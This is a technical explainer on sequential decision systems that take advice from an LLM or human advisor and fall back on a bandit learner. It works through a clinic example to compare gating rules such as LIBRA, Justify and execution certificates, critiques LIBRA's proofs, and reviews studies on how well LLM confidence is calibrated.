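# Robustness to a Faulty Advisor: When a Sequential Decision System Should Fall Back on Its Own Statistical Learner

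## What is the problem, and what are the parts of such a system?

A sequential decision system makes a long series of choices and observes a result after each one. Examples include hospital software that picks a treatment for each patient and a website that picks a headline for each visitor. Many such systems can now take suggestions from an outside advisor, which may be a human expert or a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. An advisor may have useful knowledge from the first day, but its advice is not guaranteed to be good. A system is robust to a faulty advisor if it still does well when the advice is bad. Robust systems usually include a statistical learner, an algorithm that learns only from observed results, and fall back on it when the advice is not worth following.

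Suppose a clinic treats 10,000 patients one after another. For each patient, it must choose treatment A, which works 50% of the time, or treatment B, which works 70% of the time. The clinic does not know these rates. An advisor recommends A or B for every patient. After each treatment, the clinic learns whether the patient recovered, but not what the other treatment would have done.

### Learning from results alone

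Without the advisor, the system is solving a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, names medical trials as the original application. In the basic version, each treatment has a fixed success rate and patients are independent draws from the same population.

The clinic has to explore, which means sometimes using a treatment to learn about it. Suppose it tries each treatment once and then always uses whichever has the better average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, B fails on its first patient and A cures its first. B's average is then zero and A's can never drop to zero, so the clinic never tries B again.

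Regret measures the cost of such mistakes. Over a horizon of T rounds (here T = 10,000) it is the expected reward of always taking the best action, minus the expected reward of the actions actually taken:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the mean reward of action a and μ\* is the highest of these means. Each patient who receives A adds 0.2 to the clinic's regret. If everyone receives A, 2,000 fewer patients recover on average than if everyone received the best treatment.

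To explore sensibly, the learner needs a measure of its uncertainty. Slivkins puts a confidence interval around each treatment's observed success rate, extending √(2 log T / n) above and below it, where n is the number of patients who have received the treatment and log is the natural logarithm. For the clinic, 2 log T is about 18.4. After 100 patients the interval extends 0.43 in each direction, and with a total width of 0.86 it rules out almost nothing. Halving the width takes four times as many patients, so it is 0.43 after 400 patients and 0.21 after 1,600. These intervals are much more cautious than the 95% intervals in medical papers, because the chance that any of them misses the true rate at any point in the run is at most 2/T², or two in a hundred million.

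The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the rule to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. Auer and colleagues introduced the standard modern version, UCB1, in 2002. A treatment's upper end can be high because the treatment has done well or because few patients have had it, and either is a reason to use it again.

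*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows in a lemma that if every interval contains its treatment's true rate, the rule's regret on any one patient is at most the width of the chosen treatment's interval. The top of that interval is at least as high as the top of the best treatment's interval, and therefore at least as high as the best true rate. The chosen treatment's true rate is no lower than the bottom of its interval, so the two true rates differ by at most the interval's width.

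A's recovery rate is 0.2 lower than B's, so the rule can pick A only while A's interval is at least 0.2 wide. The interval becomes narrower than that after about 1,840 patients on A, which limits the regret to roughly 370 recoveries. The typical loss is much smaller. If the observed averages were exactly 0.5 and 0.7, the upper ends of the two intervals would be equal with about 310 patients on A, a loss of 62 recoveries, and about half of those patients would be among the first 1,000. A fixed schedule does worse. The simplest one in Slivkins's book tries each treatment a set number of times and then commits to one. With the book's recommended setting, the clinic would give A to about 970 patients regardless of the early results.

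### What a context adds

Patients differ, so the best action can change from one round to the next. The context is the information the system observes about a case before it chooses, such as age or blood pressure. Let x be a patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, with ages spread evenly. Suppose A succeeds at rate 0.2 + 0.6x and B at rate 0.9 − 0.4x. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7, but A is the better choice for patients with x above 0.7. A clinic that gave everyone B would have 450 fewer recoveries than one that gave each patient the better treatment.

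One could run a separate UCB learner for every possible context. Slivkins shows that the regret guarantee then grows with the square root of the number of contexts, which is hopeless for medical records with dozens of fields. A linear contextual bandit assumes instead that each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, with unknown weights. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied to choosing news stories, estimates those weights by regression and picks the action with the highest value of

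(estimated weights)·x + α √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

In this formula, x is the whole list of features, α sets how cautious the algorithm is, and M is a matrix that accumulates the features of everyone who has received that action. The second term serves as the interval, and it can vary greatly with the patient's features, even for the same action. Suppose a model has two features, a constant and age, and A's first 100 patients were all at 0.3 on the age scale. The term is about 0.10α for the next patient at 0.3, but about 0.59α for a patient at 0.9, because the learner has no data on A for anyone that old.

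### Advisor, fallback learner, gate

A system with an advisor has three parts. The advisor suggests an action. The fallback learner, such as UCB or LinUCB, proposes its own action and updates its estimates from results. The gate selects which of the two actions to carry out each round, often by comparing some measure of confidence with a threshold.

Cao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LIBRA*, built a system of this kind for choosing treatments for high blood pressure, along with changes in patients' habits. The advisor is an LLM, the fallback learner is a relative of LinUCB, and the gate turns to the LLM when the learner's interval for its own choice is too wide. Three of the same researchers had earlier put a human expert in the advisor's place (Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh (2025), in *HR-Bandit*). *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement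 Learning* (2026) carries the division over to problems in which an action also changes the situation the system faces next. Without a gate, the system has to follow either the advisor every time or the learner every time. In the clinic those policies cost the following, in expected recoveries lost:

| Who decides | Over 10,000 patients | Over 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor, always right | 0 | 0 |
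| Advisor, wrong for 3% of patients | 60 | 600 |
| Advisor, wrong for 30% | 600 | 6,000 |
| Advisor, always wrong | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| UCB learner alone, typical run | about 62 | about 99 |

Following an advisor with a fixed error rate produces regret proportional to T. Nothing corrects the advisor, so patient 9,000 is as likely to get the wrong treatment as patient 9. For any advisor, regret is at most ηT, where η, the advice error, is the largest gap between the expected reward of the best action and that of the advised action. In the clinic, η is 0.2 for any advisor that ever recommends A. The learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so over a long enough horizon it has less regret than any advisor that makes mistakes at a steady rate, however rare.

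A learner that ignores the advisor loses 62 recoveries. That is a modest number among 10,000 patients, but the losses fall mostly on the early ones, and an advisor that knew B was better would have prevented them all. With twenty treatments instead of two, the learner would have far more to try. Cao and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and describe the early exploration as costly and, in medicine, unethical.

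More basically, the fallback learner gives the system an alternative to its advisor. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how robots and other autonomous systems use LLMs, that a system can rely less on a model only if it has something else to rely on more. Without a learner, a clinic that doubts its advisor can do little about it.

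### Two things called confidence

The gate needs a measure of confidence, and the word covers two quantities that are easy to confuse.

One kind of uncertainty is the learner's uncertainty about rewards, measured by the width of its intervals. The learner calculates each width from the number of patients who have received that treatment. After the clinic's first 50 patients, 25 on each treatment, both intervals still cover every possible success rate from 0 to 1, so the learner has no firm basis for preferring either treatment. The intervals narrow by a known formula as patients accumulate, and under the assumptions of the bandit problem they contain the true success rates with the stated probability.

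The other is the advisor's certainty about its advice, expressed in a doctor's tone or in the "95% sure" that an LLM attaches to a recommendation. No formula connects this certainty to the clinic's results. At patient 51, the advisor may recommend A with 95% certainty while the learner's intervals are still too wide to rule out either treatment as the better one. Wide intervals show that the learner's data don't settle which treatment is better, but they aren't evidence that the advisor is right. A gate that defers to the advisor whenever the learner is unsure therefore relies on an assumption about the advisor's quality.

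Advisors also fail in different ways. Suppose two advisors are each wrong for 2,000 of the 10,000 patients, so that following either one throughout loses 400 recoveries. The first reports 50% certainty for 4,000 patients and is wrong for half of them; for the other 6,000 it reports near-certainty and is always right. This advisor is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The second reports 95% certainty for every patient. A gate that discards advice below 90% certainty removes all of the first advisor's errors but none of the second's. Because the second advisor reports the same certainty whether it is right or wrong, the evidence against it has to come from results or from an audit, which is a check of the advisor against the truth that does not depend on the advisor.

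LLMs can fail in the second way. Cao and colleagues warn of recommendations that sound convincing but have no clinical basis. Samani and Atkeson describe a block-stacking test in which GPT-4 wrote plans and then judged whether they were valid. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so a system that relied on GPT-4 to check its own plans would have accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-4 is much older than current models, and these rates may not hold for them.

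### Where the ideas come from

These systems draw on two bodies of theory. The older is prediction with expert advice, in which a decision maker hears from several experts each round and afterwards sees how each of them would have done. In the weighted majority algorithm, all experts start with equal weight, and each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by a factor below one. This limits how far the decision maker's total mistakes can exceed the best expert's. The clinic has less information because it sees only the outcome of the treatment it gave. The Exp4 algorithm works with this limited feedback, and Slivkins gives its regret as at most a constant times √(K T log N) for K actions, T rounds and N experts.

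The newer is the study of algorithms with predictions, which supplied the terms consistency and robustness. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, studied which item a computer should drop from a small fast memory to make room for another. A learned predictor guesses when the computer will next need each item. They showed that obeying the predictor can go very badly even when its average error is low. They then modified a classical algorithm so that it improves with better predictions, while its worst case stays about as good as is possible without predictions.

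In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018) studied a simpler problem, whether to rent skis by the day or buy them without knowing how long the season will last. They measured an algorithm by the worst ratio of its cost to the cost of the best decision in hindsight. Their algorithm has a setting λ between 0 and 1, and it costs at most 1 + λ times the best cost when the prediction is perfect and at most 1 + 1/λ times when the prediction is terrible. At λ = 0.5 those ratios are 1.5 and 3. At λ = 0.1, which suits someone who trusts the prediction, they are 1.1 and 11.

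Consistency measures performance when the advice is good, and robustness measures performance however bad the advice is. Purohit and colleagues credit both concepts to Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's work on caching, but that work uses "robust" to mean that a better predictor gives a better result, and calls the worst-case cap "competitive". *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) credits Purohit and colleagues with the first definitions and notes that the exact meanings still differ from paper to paper.

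Bandit problems also use the terms consistency and robustness, and measure both in regret. For the clinic, consistency is the number of recoveries lost when the advisor recommends B every time, and robustness is the number lost with the worst possible advisor. Always following the advisor loses no recoveries in the first case and 2,000 in the second, while always ignoring it loses about 62 in both. A gate is useful if it loses close to 0 with the good advisor and somewhere near 62 with the bad one.

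## Which threshold rule should decide between advisor and learner?

Three recent gates compare a threshold with different quantities from the learner's confidence intervals. LIBRA, the blood-pressure system by Cao and colleagues, uses the width of the interval for the learner's own proposal. LLINBO-Justify uses the upper end of the interval for the advised action, and a test called the execution certificate uses the lower end. With an advisor that always names the worse treatment, the clinic loses about 62 recoveries in 10,000 patients or 2,000, depending on which quantity the gate uses.

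Let U(a) and L(a) be the upper and lower ends of the interval for action a, and let W(a) = U(a) − L(a) be its width. The fallback learner uses UCB, so it proposes the action with the highest U. The bounds below hold whenever every interval contains its action's true mean reward.

### How each gate works

For each patient, LIBRA first works out the learner's proposal, which is a treatment together with a small change of habits. If

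W(proposal) > Δ

the system queries the LLM and carries out whatever it recommends. Otherwise it carries out the proposal. In both cases it then observes the result and updates the interval of the treatment that the patient received.

The loss on one patient has a simple bound. If the LLM decides, the loss is at most the advice error η, by definition. If the learner decides, the loss is at most W(proposal), as for any UCB learner, and the gate has just checked that this width is no more than Δ. Cao and colleagues combine the two cases into one formula:

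loss ≤ max(1, η/Δ) × min(Δ, W(proposal))

Suppose Δ and η are both 0.2, and 100 patients have received the proposed treatment, which makes its interval 0.86 wide. The learner's own bound on the next patient's loss is then 0.86, while LIBRA's is 0.2. This is LIBRA's warm-start guarantee, and Cao and colleagues list a guarantee of the same name for HR-Bandit, the earlier system with a human expert.

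LLINBO-Justify comes from Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best settings of a slow or expensive experiment in as few trials as possible. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to let an LLM suggest the next trial. One application is a 3D printer with five adjustable settings, where each print takes hours. The fallback learner is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every combination of settings x, tried or not, it supplies a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The interval runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and a larger β gives a wider, more cautious interval.

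Justify queries the LLM on every round and accepts the suggestion if

U(advised) > highest U − ψ

where ψ is a tolerance that the user chooses. Otherwise the system carries out the learner's proposal. The loss on one round is at most ψ + W(action carried out).

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* contains a much stricter test, the execution certificate. The system may carry out the advised action only if

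L(advised) ≥ highest U − ε

Advice that passes the test loses at most ε, because the best action's true mean is at most the highest U and the advised action's true mean is at least its own L. When the learner acts instead, the loss is at most W(proposal). Because the highest U is at least as high as the advised action's own U, advice cannot pass until the advised action's interval is no wider than ε.

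### Why Justify is safe with any advisor

Justify makes no assumption about the advisor's quality, and its proof is only a few lines long. Let a be the action the system carries out, whether it came from the advisor or the learner.

1. The best action's true mean is at most the highest U.
2. The highest U is at most U(a) + ψ. If a came from the advisor, the acceptance test guarantees this. If a came from the learner, U(a) is the highest U.
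3. The true mean of a is at least L(a).

Subtracting the third line from the first two gives

loss ≤ U(a) + ψ − L(a) = ψ + W(a)

W(a) belongs to the action that the system carried out, so a large loss requires that action's interval to be wide. Each time the system carries out the action, the result narrows the interval.

In the clinic, the interval for a treatment has width 8.58/√n after n patients have received it, so the widths over its first n patients add up to at most 17.2√n. For two treatments and 10,000 patients, the total is at most about 2,430, regardless of what the advisor recommended and in what order. This bound is useless at this horizon because only 2,000 recoveries are at stake, but it becomes informative over longer ones. Allowing for the slightly wider intervals that a longer horizon requires, the bound falls from 0.24 recoveries per patient over 10,000 patients to 0.086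 over 100,000 and 0.03 over a million. A system that kept making mistakes at a steady rate would therefore eventually exceed it.

Chang and colleagues do the same calculation for the Gaussian process. The standard deviations at the settings tried add up to at most √(4(T + 2)γ), where γ is the most information T observations can give about the unknown function. For the usual smooth functions, γ grows slowly enough that the average loss per round goes to zero.

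The tolerances also add up, and the proof does not bound their sum. The user has to choose ψ so that it shrinks over time and its total grows no faster than √T. A tolerance of ψ₀/√t on round t satisfies this. Chang and colleagues use the more cautious ψ₀/t in their experiments and set ψ₀ from the Gaussian process's largest variance after the first few observations.

### An advisor that is always wrong

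Suppose the clinic's advisor recommends treatment A, which works 50% of the time, for every patient. Assume the observed averages equal the true rates, as in the earlier calculations.

The clinic starts with no data, so both intervals are infinitely wide. Under LIBRA's gate, the system therefore queries the advisor, and the first patient receives A. For the second patient, the learner proposes B, because an untried treatment's interval has the highest upper end. B's interval is wider than Δ, so the system queries the advisor again and the patient receives A. The result narrows A's interval and leaves B's unchanged. This repeats for every later patient, so nobody receives B and the clinic loses 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 recoveries, as many as it would lose with no gate.

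The gate fails because the learner is uncertain about B, but the system responds by collecting more data on A. Always following the advisor can prevent the learner from getting the data it needs to override the advice.

Giving each treatment one patient at the start does not help. B's interval is then 8.6 wide, though success rates only run from 0 to 1, and it stays that wide. With Δ = 0.2, the learner takes over only after about 1,840 patients have received B, and only the advisor can send them there while the gate is open. A larger Δ does not help much either. LIBRA's own formula gives an untried treatment a wide but finite interval. Any Δ below that starting width leaves the system stuck in the same way, and a Δ above it means the system never consults the advisor.

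The problem remains when the advisor sometimes names the better treatment, B. If it names B for a share q of patients, B's interval takes about 1,840/q patients to narrow to 0.2. An advisor that is wrong for 30% of patients keeps control for about 2,630 patients, and the clinic loses 158 recoveries. One that is wrong for 70% keeps control for about 6,140, and the clinic loses 860. If the advisor is wrong for 90%, the interval is still too wide at patient 10,000, and the clinic loses 1,800.

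Justify handles the same advisor very differently. A neglected treatment keeps a high upper end, which leads the system to reject further advice to neglect it. Suppose each treatment has had one patient, so the upper ends are 4.8 for A and 5.0 for B. If the tolerance is large enough for the system to accept A once more, A's upper end drops to 3.5 while B's stays at 5.0. The system then rejects the next recommendation of A and assigns that patient to B.

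How much the clinic loses still depends on ψ. With a constant ψ of 0.1, the system gives A to about 880 patients and loses 175 recoveries. With a constant ψ of 0.2, which equals the true difference between the treatments, it keeps the two groups the same size and loses 1,000. With ψ = 1/√t, it gives A to about 340 patients and loses 67, slightly more than the 62 that the learner loses on its own.

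A never passes the certificate at ε = 0.1 or 0.2, because B's upper end is at least 0.7 and A's lower end is below 0.5, so the gap between them is always more than 0.2. The learner therefore makes every decision, and the loss is about 62.

### What LIBRA's proofs leave out

The text that Cao and colleagues posted in January 2026 contains two theorems that seem to rule out the clinic's result. Theorem 3.2 concerns the number of queries. It states that the system adopts the LLM's recommendation in a number of rounds that grows only with the square of log T, and in proportion to 1/Δ². It makes no assumption about the quality of the advice. Theorem 3.3 concerns regret:

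R(T) ≤ max(1, η/Δ) × min(ΔT, C·d·√(KT))

Here d is the number of features that describe a patient, K is the number of treatments, and C collects constants and logarithms. The second term in the minimum is the bound for the learner alone. The clinic is a special case of LIBRA's problem, with one constant feature and no habits to change, so both theorems should apply to it.

The proof of Theorem 3.2, in the appendix, begins with the gate's condition that the system queries only when the proposal's interval is wider than Δ. The next line applies this condition to the action the system carries out. The rest of the proof counts how often the system can carry out a treatment while that treatment's interval is still wide. This count is small because each use narrows the interval.

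The two actions are the same only if the LLM recommends what the learner proposed. The appendix doesn't cover the case where the LLM recommends something else, although the chance of a different recommendation is the main reason to ask. In the clinic, the learner proposes B and the system carries out A. After about 1,840 patients, A's interval is narrower than 0.2 and the substituted line is false. Applying the proof's count to the clinic's intervals would allow at most about 3,700 queries, but the system makes 10,000.

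The proof of Theorem 3.3 has a related gap. It correctly adds up the one-round bounds, but then takes the sum of the proposals' widths from the analysis of the learner running alone. A learner running alone carries out all its proposals, so their intervals narrow. Under LIBRA, the advisor can prevent a proposal from ever being carried out, in which case the widths add up in proportion to T.

With 10,000 patients and Δ = 0.2, the mistake is not visible because the clinic's loss of 2,000 exactly equals ΔT, the first term in the minimum. With 100,000 patients, the second term is smaller. It is about 8,600 using the clinic's intervals, but the clinic actually loses 20,000.

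The one-round bound still holds because it doesn't depend on what happened to earlier proposals. Summing it over the run shows that regret is at most T times the larger of η and Δ. This is a meaningful guarantee for a good advisor with a small Δ, but for a bad advisor it is no better than the bound for always following the advisor.

Advice changes the data that the learner receives, so a guarantee for the learner alone may not hold in the rounds where it acts inside a larger system. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* states the required guarantee as a separate condition, "intervention stability", and proves it for UCB-style learners by summing the confidence-interval widths of only those proposals that the system carried out. These widths shrink whatever the advisor does. The total regret is then at most that sum,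 plus ε for each piece of accepted advice, plus a small term for the chance that an interval misses the true value.

### The claim that LIBRA never does worse

In their abstract, Cao and colleagues claim that LIBRA will always do at least as well as the learner alone, however poor the LLM's advice. Their theorem as stated is weaker than this, and its proof also has a gap.

The factor max(1, η/Δ) equals one only if Δ is at least as large as the advice error η. With Δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the factor is 4, so the theorem allows up to four times the learner's bound. The paper later makes its claim conditional, stating that LIBRA does no worse provided that Δ is a cautious overestimate of η. The clinic does not know η, so it would have to estimate how bad the advisor can be. The paper suggests asking clinicians to assess the LLM, or adjusting Δ during the run using held-out data, either of which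 would bring in information that the gate does not produce.

The theorem also compares upper bounds, so a system can stay within the learner's bound and still lose far more than the learner does. For example, the advisor that is wrong for 30% of patients has an advice error of 0.2. With Δ = 0.2 the condition holds, but the clinic loses 158 recoveries, while the learner alone would typically lose 62.

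### A repair

A second check fixes the query count. When the proposal's interval is wider than Δ, the system still queries the advisor, but it follows the recommendation only if the advised action's interval is also wider than Δ. Otherwise, it carries out the proposal.

Every query now leads to an action with a wide interval, whichever source it came from. This is the line that the proof of Theorem 3.2 needs, and the rest of that proof then works as written. Regret is at most

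η × (number of recommendations followed) + (sum of widths of proposals carried out)

The first term grows only as a power of log T. The second has the same √T bound as the learner alone, because the system now counts only proposals it carried out. Together, these bounds give a no-harm guarantee.

With the advisor that always names A, the repaired system follows the advice until about 1,840 patients have received A, losing 368 recoveries. A's interval is then narrow enough to fail the second check, so the system switches to B and never returns to A. Over 100,000 patients, the loss is about 460 recoveries instead of 20,000. A small Δ is now the dangerous setting, because A's interval takes more patients to narrow. At Δ = 0.1 it takes about 7,370, and the loss over 10,000 patients rises to about 1,470.

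The system can also limit how often it follows advice. Another of Chang and colleagues' gates, LLINBO-Transient, does this by picking at random between the advisor and the learner on each round. The learner's chance of being picked rises to 100% on a fixed schedule. With the schedule they suggest, the clinic would follow the advisor for about 67 of the first 100 patients and never again. Even a hostile advisor could then cause a direct loss of at most about 13 recoveries. The total loss would stay near 62, because the learner would have given A to more than 67 patients anyway.

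### An advisor that is always right

Now suppose the advisor recommends B every time. The original LIBRA gate loses nothing. As before, the clinic never tries A, so A's interval never narrows and the system queries the advisor 10,000 times. The gate cannot distinguish this run from the disastrous one because in both, the learner has data on only one treatment.

The repaired gate does worse with this advisor. It follows the advice until B's interval is narrow, then rejects it and tries A. By patient 10,000 it has given A to about 310 patients and lost the same 62 recoveries as the learner alone, but the losses come late in the run, so patients treated early benefit. Any gate that checks the advice has to give some patients the treatment the advisor rejected.

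With Justify, good advice has an effect whenever the learner would explore A and B's upper end is within ψ of A's. A constant ψ of 0.1 cuts the loss from 62 to 31. The shrinking tolerance 1/√t, which protects well against the bad advisor, cuts it only to 57.

The certificate accepts the good advice late. At ε = 0.1, B's interval must be no wider than 0.1, which takes about 7,370 patients on B, so the certificate first accepts the advice at around patient 7,660. By then the learner has given A to 295 of the 310 patients who would have received it without any advisor, so the advice leads to only three more recoveries. At ε = 0.2, the certificate starts accepting the advice at around patient 2,050, after two thirds of the learner's losses have occurred.

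| Gate | Threshold | Advisor always wrong | Advisor always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | none | 62 | 62 |
| LIBRA as printed | Δ = 0.2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| LIBRA with the second check | Δ = 0.2 | 368 | 62 |
| Justify | ψ = 0.2 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Justify | ψ = 0.1 | 175 | 31 |
| Justify | ψ = 1/√t | 67 | 57 |
| Certificate | ε = 0.2 | 62 | 41 |
| Certificate | ε = 0.1 | 62 | 59 |

The table gives expected recoveries lost over 10,000 patients. In these results, the certificate at ε = 0.2 never does worse than the learner and saves 21 recoveries with the good advisor. But it saves none in the first 2,000 patients, when the learner has the least data and a good advisor could help most. The paper describes the certificate as deliberately conservative in early learning.

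A looser ε would let the advice in sooner, from about patient 580 at ε = 0.4. The certificate would then guarantee only a loss of at most 0.4 per patient, twice the largest loss possible in this clinic. The system happens to keep out the bad advisor at that setting too, but at ε = 0.5 it lets A through late in the run and the loss rises to more than 500. The user would need to know the difference between the treatments to tell which values of ε are too loose.

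When the designer knows nothing about the advisor, Justify with a shrinking tolerance and the certificate are both defensible, but LIBRA's printed rule is not, because its result depends entirely on which treatment the advisor recommends.

### Asking and obeying are separate decisions

LIBRA treats querying the LLM and following its answer as a single decision. When the interval is wide, it does both, and it cannot reject a bad answer after seeing it. Justify can reject an answer, but it queries the LLM on every round. This is wasteful if each query costs money or delays treatment, because most of the answers only repeat what the learner was about to do.

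*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* treats the query as a purchase, and decides on it before seeing the answer. The system first predicts which answers the advisor might give and how likely each one is. For each possible answer, it works out what it would actually do next. That includes the cases where the answer fails the certificate, where it is too garbled to use, or where the learner's estimates favour its own proposal. The estimated value of asking is

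V = (average value of what the system would do after the answer) − (value of what it would do without asking)

The system buys the answer only if

V − e ≥ c

where c is the price of a query and e is a margin for error in the estimate. It must also have some of its query budget left.

Suppose that late in the clinic's run the learner is about to try A again, although it estimates success rates of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The system predicts that the advisor will name B with probability 0.8, and B would pass the certificate. An answer of A would change nothing, so the estimated value of asking is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 recoveries. If the query's price is equivalent to 0.05 recoveries, the query is worth making with a margin for error of 0.08, but not with one of 0.12. For a patient to whom the learner already intends to give B, the estimated value is zero, because an answer of B would change nothing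 and the certificate would block an answer of A.

This rule can reverse LIBRA's behaviour. At the start of the run, when the intervals are widest, LIBRA always queries the LLM. But no answer could pass the certificate then, so a system that uses both tests would gain nothing from asking. The exception is a system with a tested model of how the advisor's answers relate to the truth. It can update its estimates from an answer without carrying out the advised action, so an answer can be worth requesting even if the system would never follow it.

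The purchase rule has its own guarantee if the estimated value V is always within e of the true value. When the system buys an answer, the true value is at least V − e, which is at least the price c, so no purchase loses on average. When it declines an answer, V is less than c + e, so the true value is less than c + 2e and the system misses a net gain of less than 2e.

The threshold rule depends on a margin that is both valid and small. In the paper's trials, the margin that satisfied the proof was so large that the system never made a query.

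The guarantee also covers each purchase separately. It does not account for a query that would be more valuable later, when the budget has run out, or for one whose answer changes what the learner goes on to learn. Some answers are useful more than once, and the paper has a simple formula for this case. Suppose an answer is good with probability q, the system can reuse it for m similar patients, and each time it replaces an action that loses g with one that loses at most ε. Its value after paying for the query is at least

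q × m × (g − ε) − c

With q = 0.8, g = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, an answer used for one patient is worth 0.08 recoveries before subtracting its price, and an answer used for ten is worth 0.8. The system stores such answers and rechecks the certificate each time it uses one. In the clinic, the same recommendation could be used for every patient for whom the learner would otherwise choose A.

The certificate limits the damage from advice that the system carries out, but every query still uses some of the budget. An advisor that always names A can therefore use up the budget even if no patient ever receives A on its recommendation. To prevent this, the system has to learn to predict the advisor's answers, so that the estimated value of the next query falls below its price.

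## Can the system trust what the advisor says about its own confidence?

The gates in the previous section use the learner's confidence intervals but not the advisor's confidence. If the advisor's confidence were informative, a gate could use it from the first patient, when the learner's intervals are still too wide to support a decision. Researchers have tested how well several confidence signals from language models match the truth, and the confidence levels that models state are usually too high. A system can correct for that using a record of past advice, but many models are also about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and rescaling cannot fix that.

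### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage as text, just like the rest of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

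The system can also estimate the advisor's confidence from the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the clinic asks for a single letter, A or B, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. In longer answers, the probabilities also depend on the wording. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a model appears uncertain when it could phrase the same correct answer in several ways. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities.

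The system can also ask the advisor the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. An advisor that is guessing tends to give different answers, but one that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time.

### When repeated answers repeat one error

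Researchers often score a confidence signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question a model got wrong and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors were a larger share of their mistakes.

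Newer models show the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on the US law school admission test. When a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong answer in all five attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the smaller model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so fewer questions were at risk overall.

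A model's repeated answers can therefore agree with each other and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and found that when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tried to use agreement, token entropy and the probability margin of the answer token to identify the GPQA questions on which two small models would benefit from a majority vote, but all three signals failed.

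The relationship between token probability and correctness can even reverse. In one of the Qwen3 models Althoubi tested, answers with higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off and less likely to be right when it was on, so a threshold tuned in one mode would select the worse advice in the other.

### When to follow the advice

Let p be the chance that the advised treatment is the better one for this patient, and q the chance that the learner's choice is. If the wrong treatment lowers the patient's chance of recovery by g, the expected losses are

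following the advisor: (1 − p) × g

following the learner: (1 − q) × g

The system should therefore follow the advice when p is greater than q. To keep p calibrated, the system must estimate it from how often past advice given with the same confidence was right. If the advisor's mistakes are more harmful than the learner's, the rule needs a separate g for each.

Suppose the better treatment varies from patient to patient and g is always 0.2. The advisor states 90% confidence every time but is right for 60% of patients, while the learner is right for 70%. A gate that compares 90% with 70% always follows the advisor. Over 10,000 patients, it gives 4,000 the wrong treatment and loses 800 recoveries. A calibrated gate compares 60% with 70%, always follows the learner, and loses 600.

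Calibration saves 200 recoveries here, but the advisor still contributes nothing. It would contribute if its confidence varied with its accuracy. Suppose it states 95% confidence for half the patients and is right for 80% of them, and states 85% for the other half and is right for 40%. Its average confidence is still 90% and its average accuracy is still 60%, but the gate can now follow the advisor in the first group and the learner in the second. If the learner is right 70% of the time in both groups, the loss falls to 500, which is better than either achieves alone. This works even though both of the advisor's stated confidence levels are much too high.

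The system has to estimate p from a record that scores the advice as the advisor first gave it, before any correction. In the block-stacking study that Samani and Atkeson review, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid. After a separate checker returned the errors for revision, 88 were valid. A gate that used 88% would greatly overestimate the reliability of GPT-4's unchecked advice.

### Current models on questions with one answer

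ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

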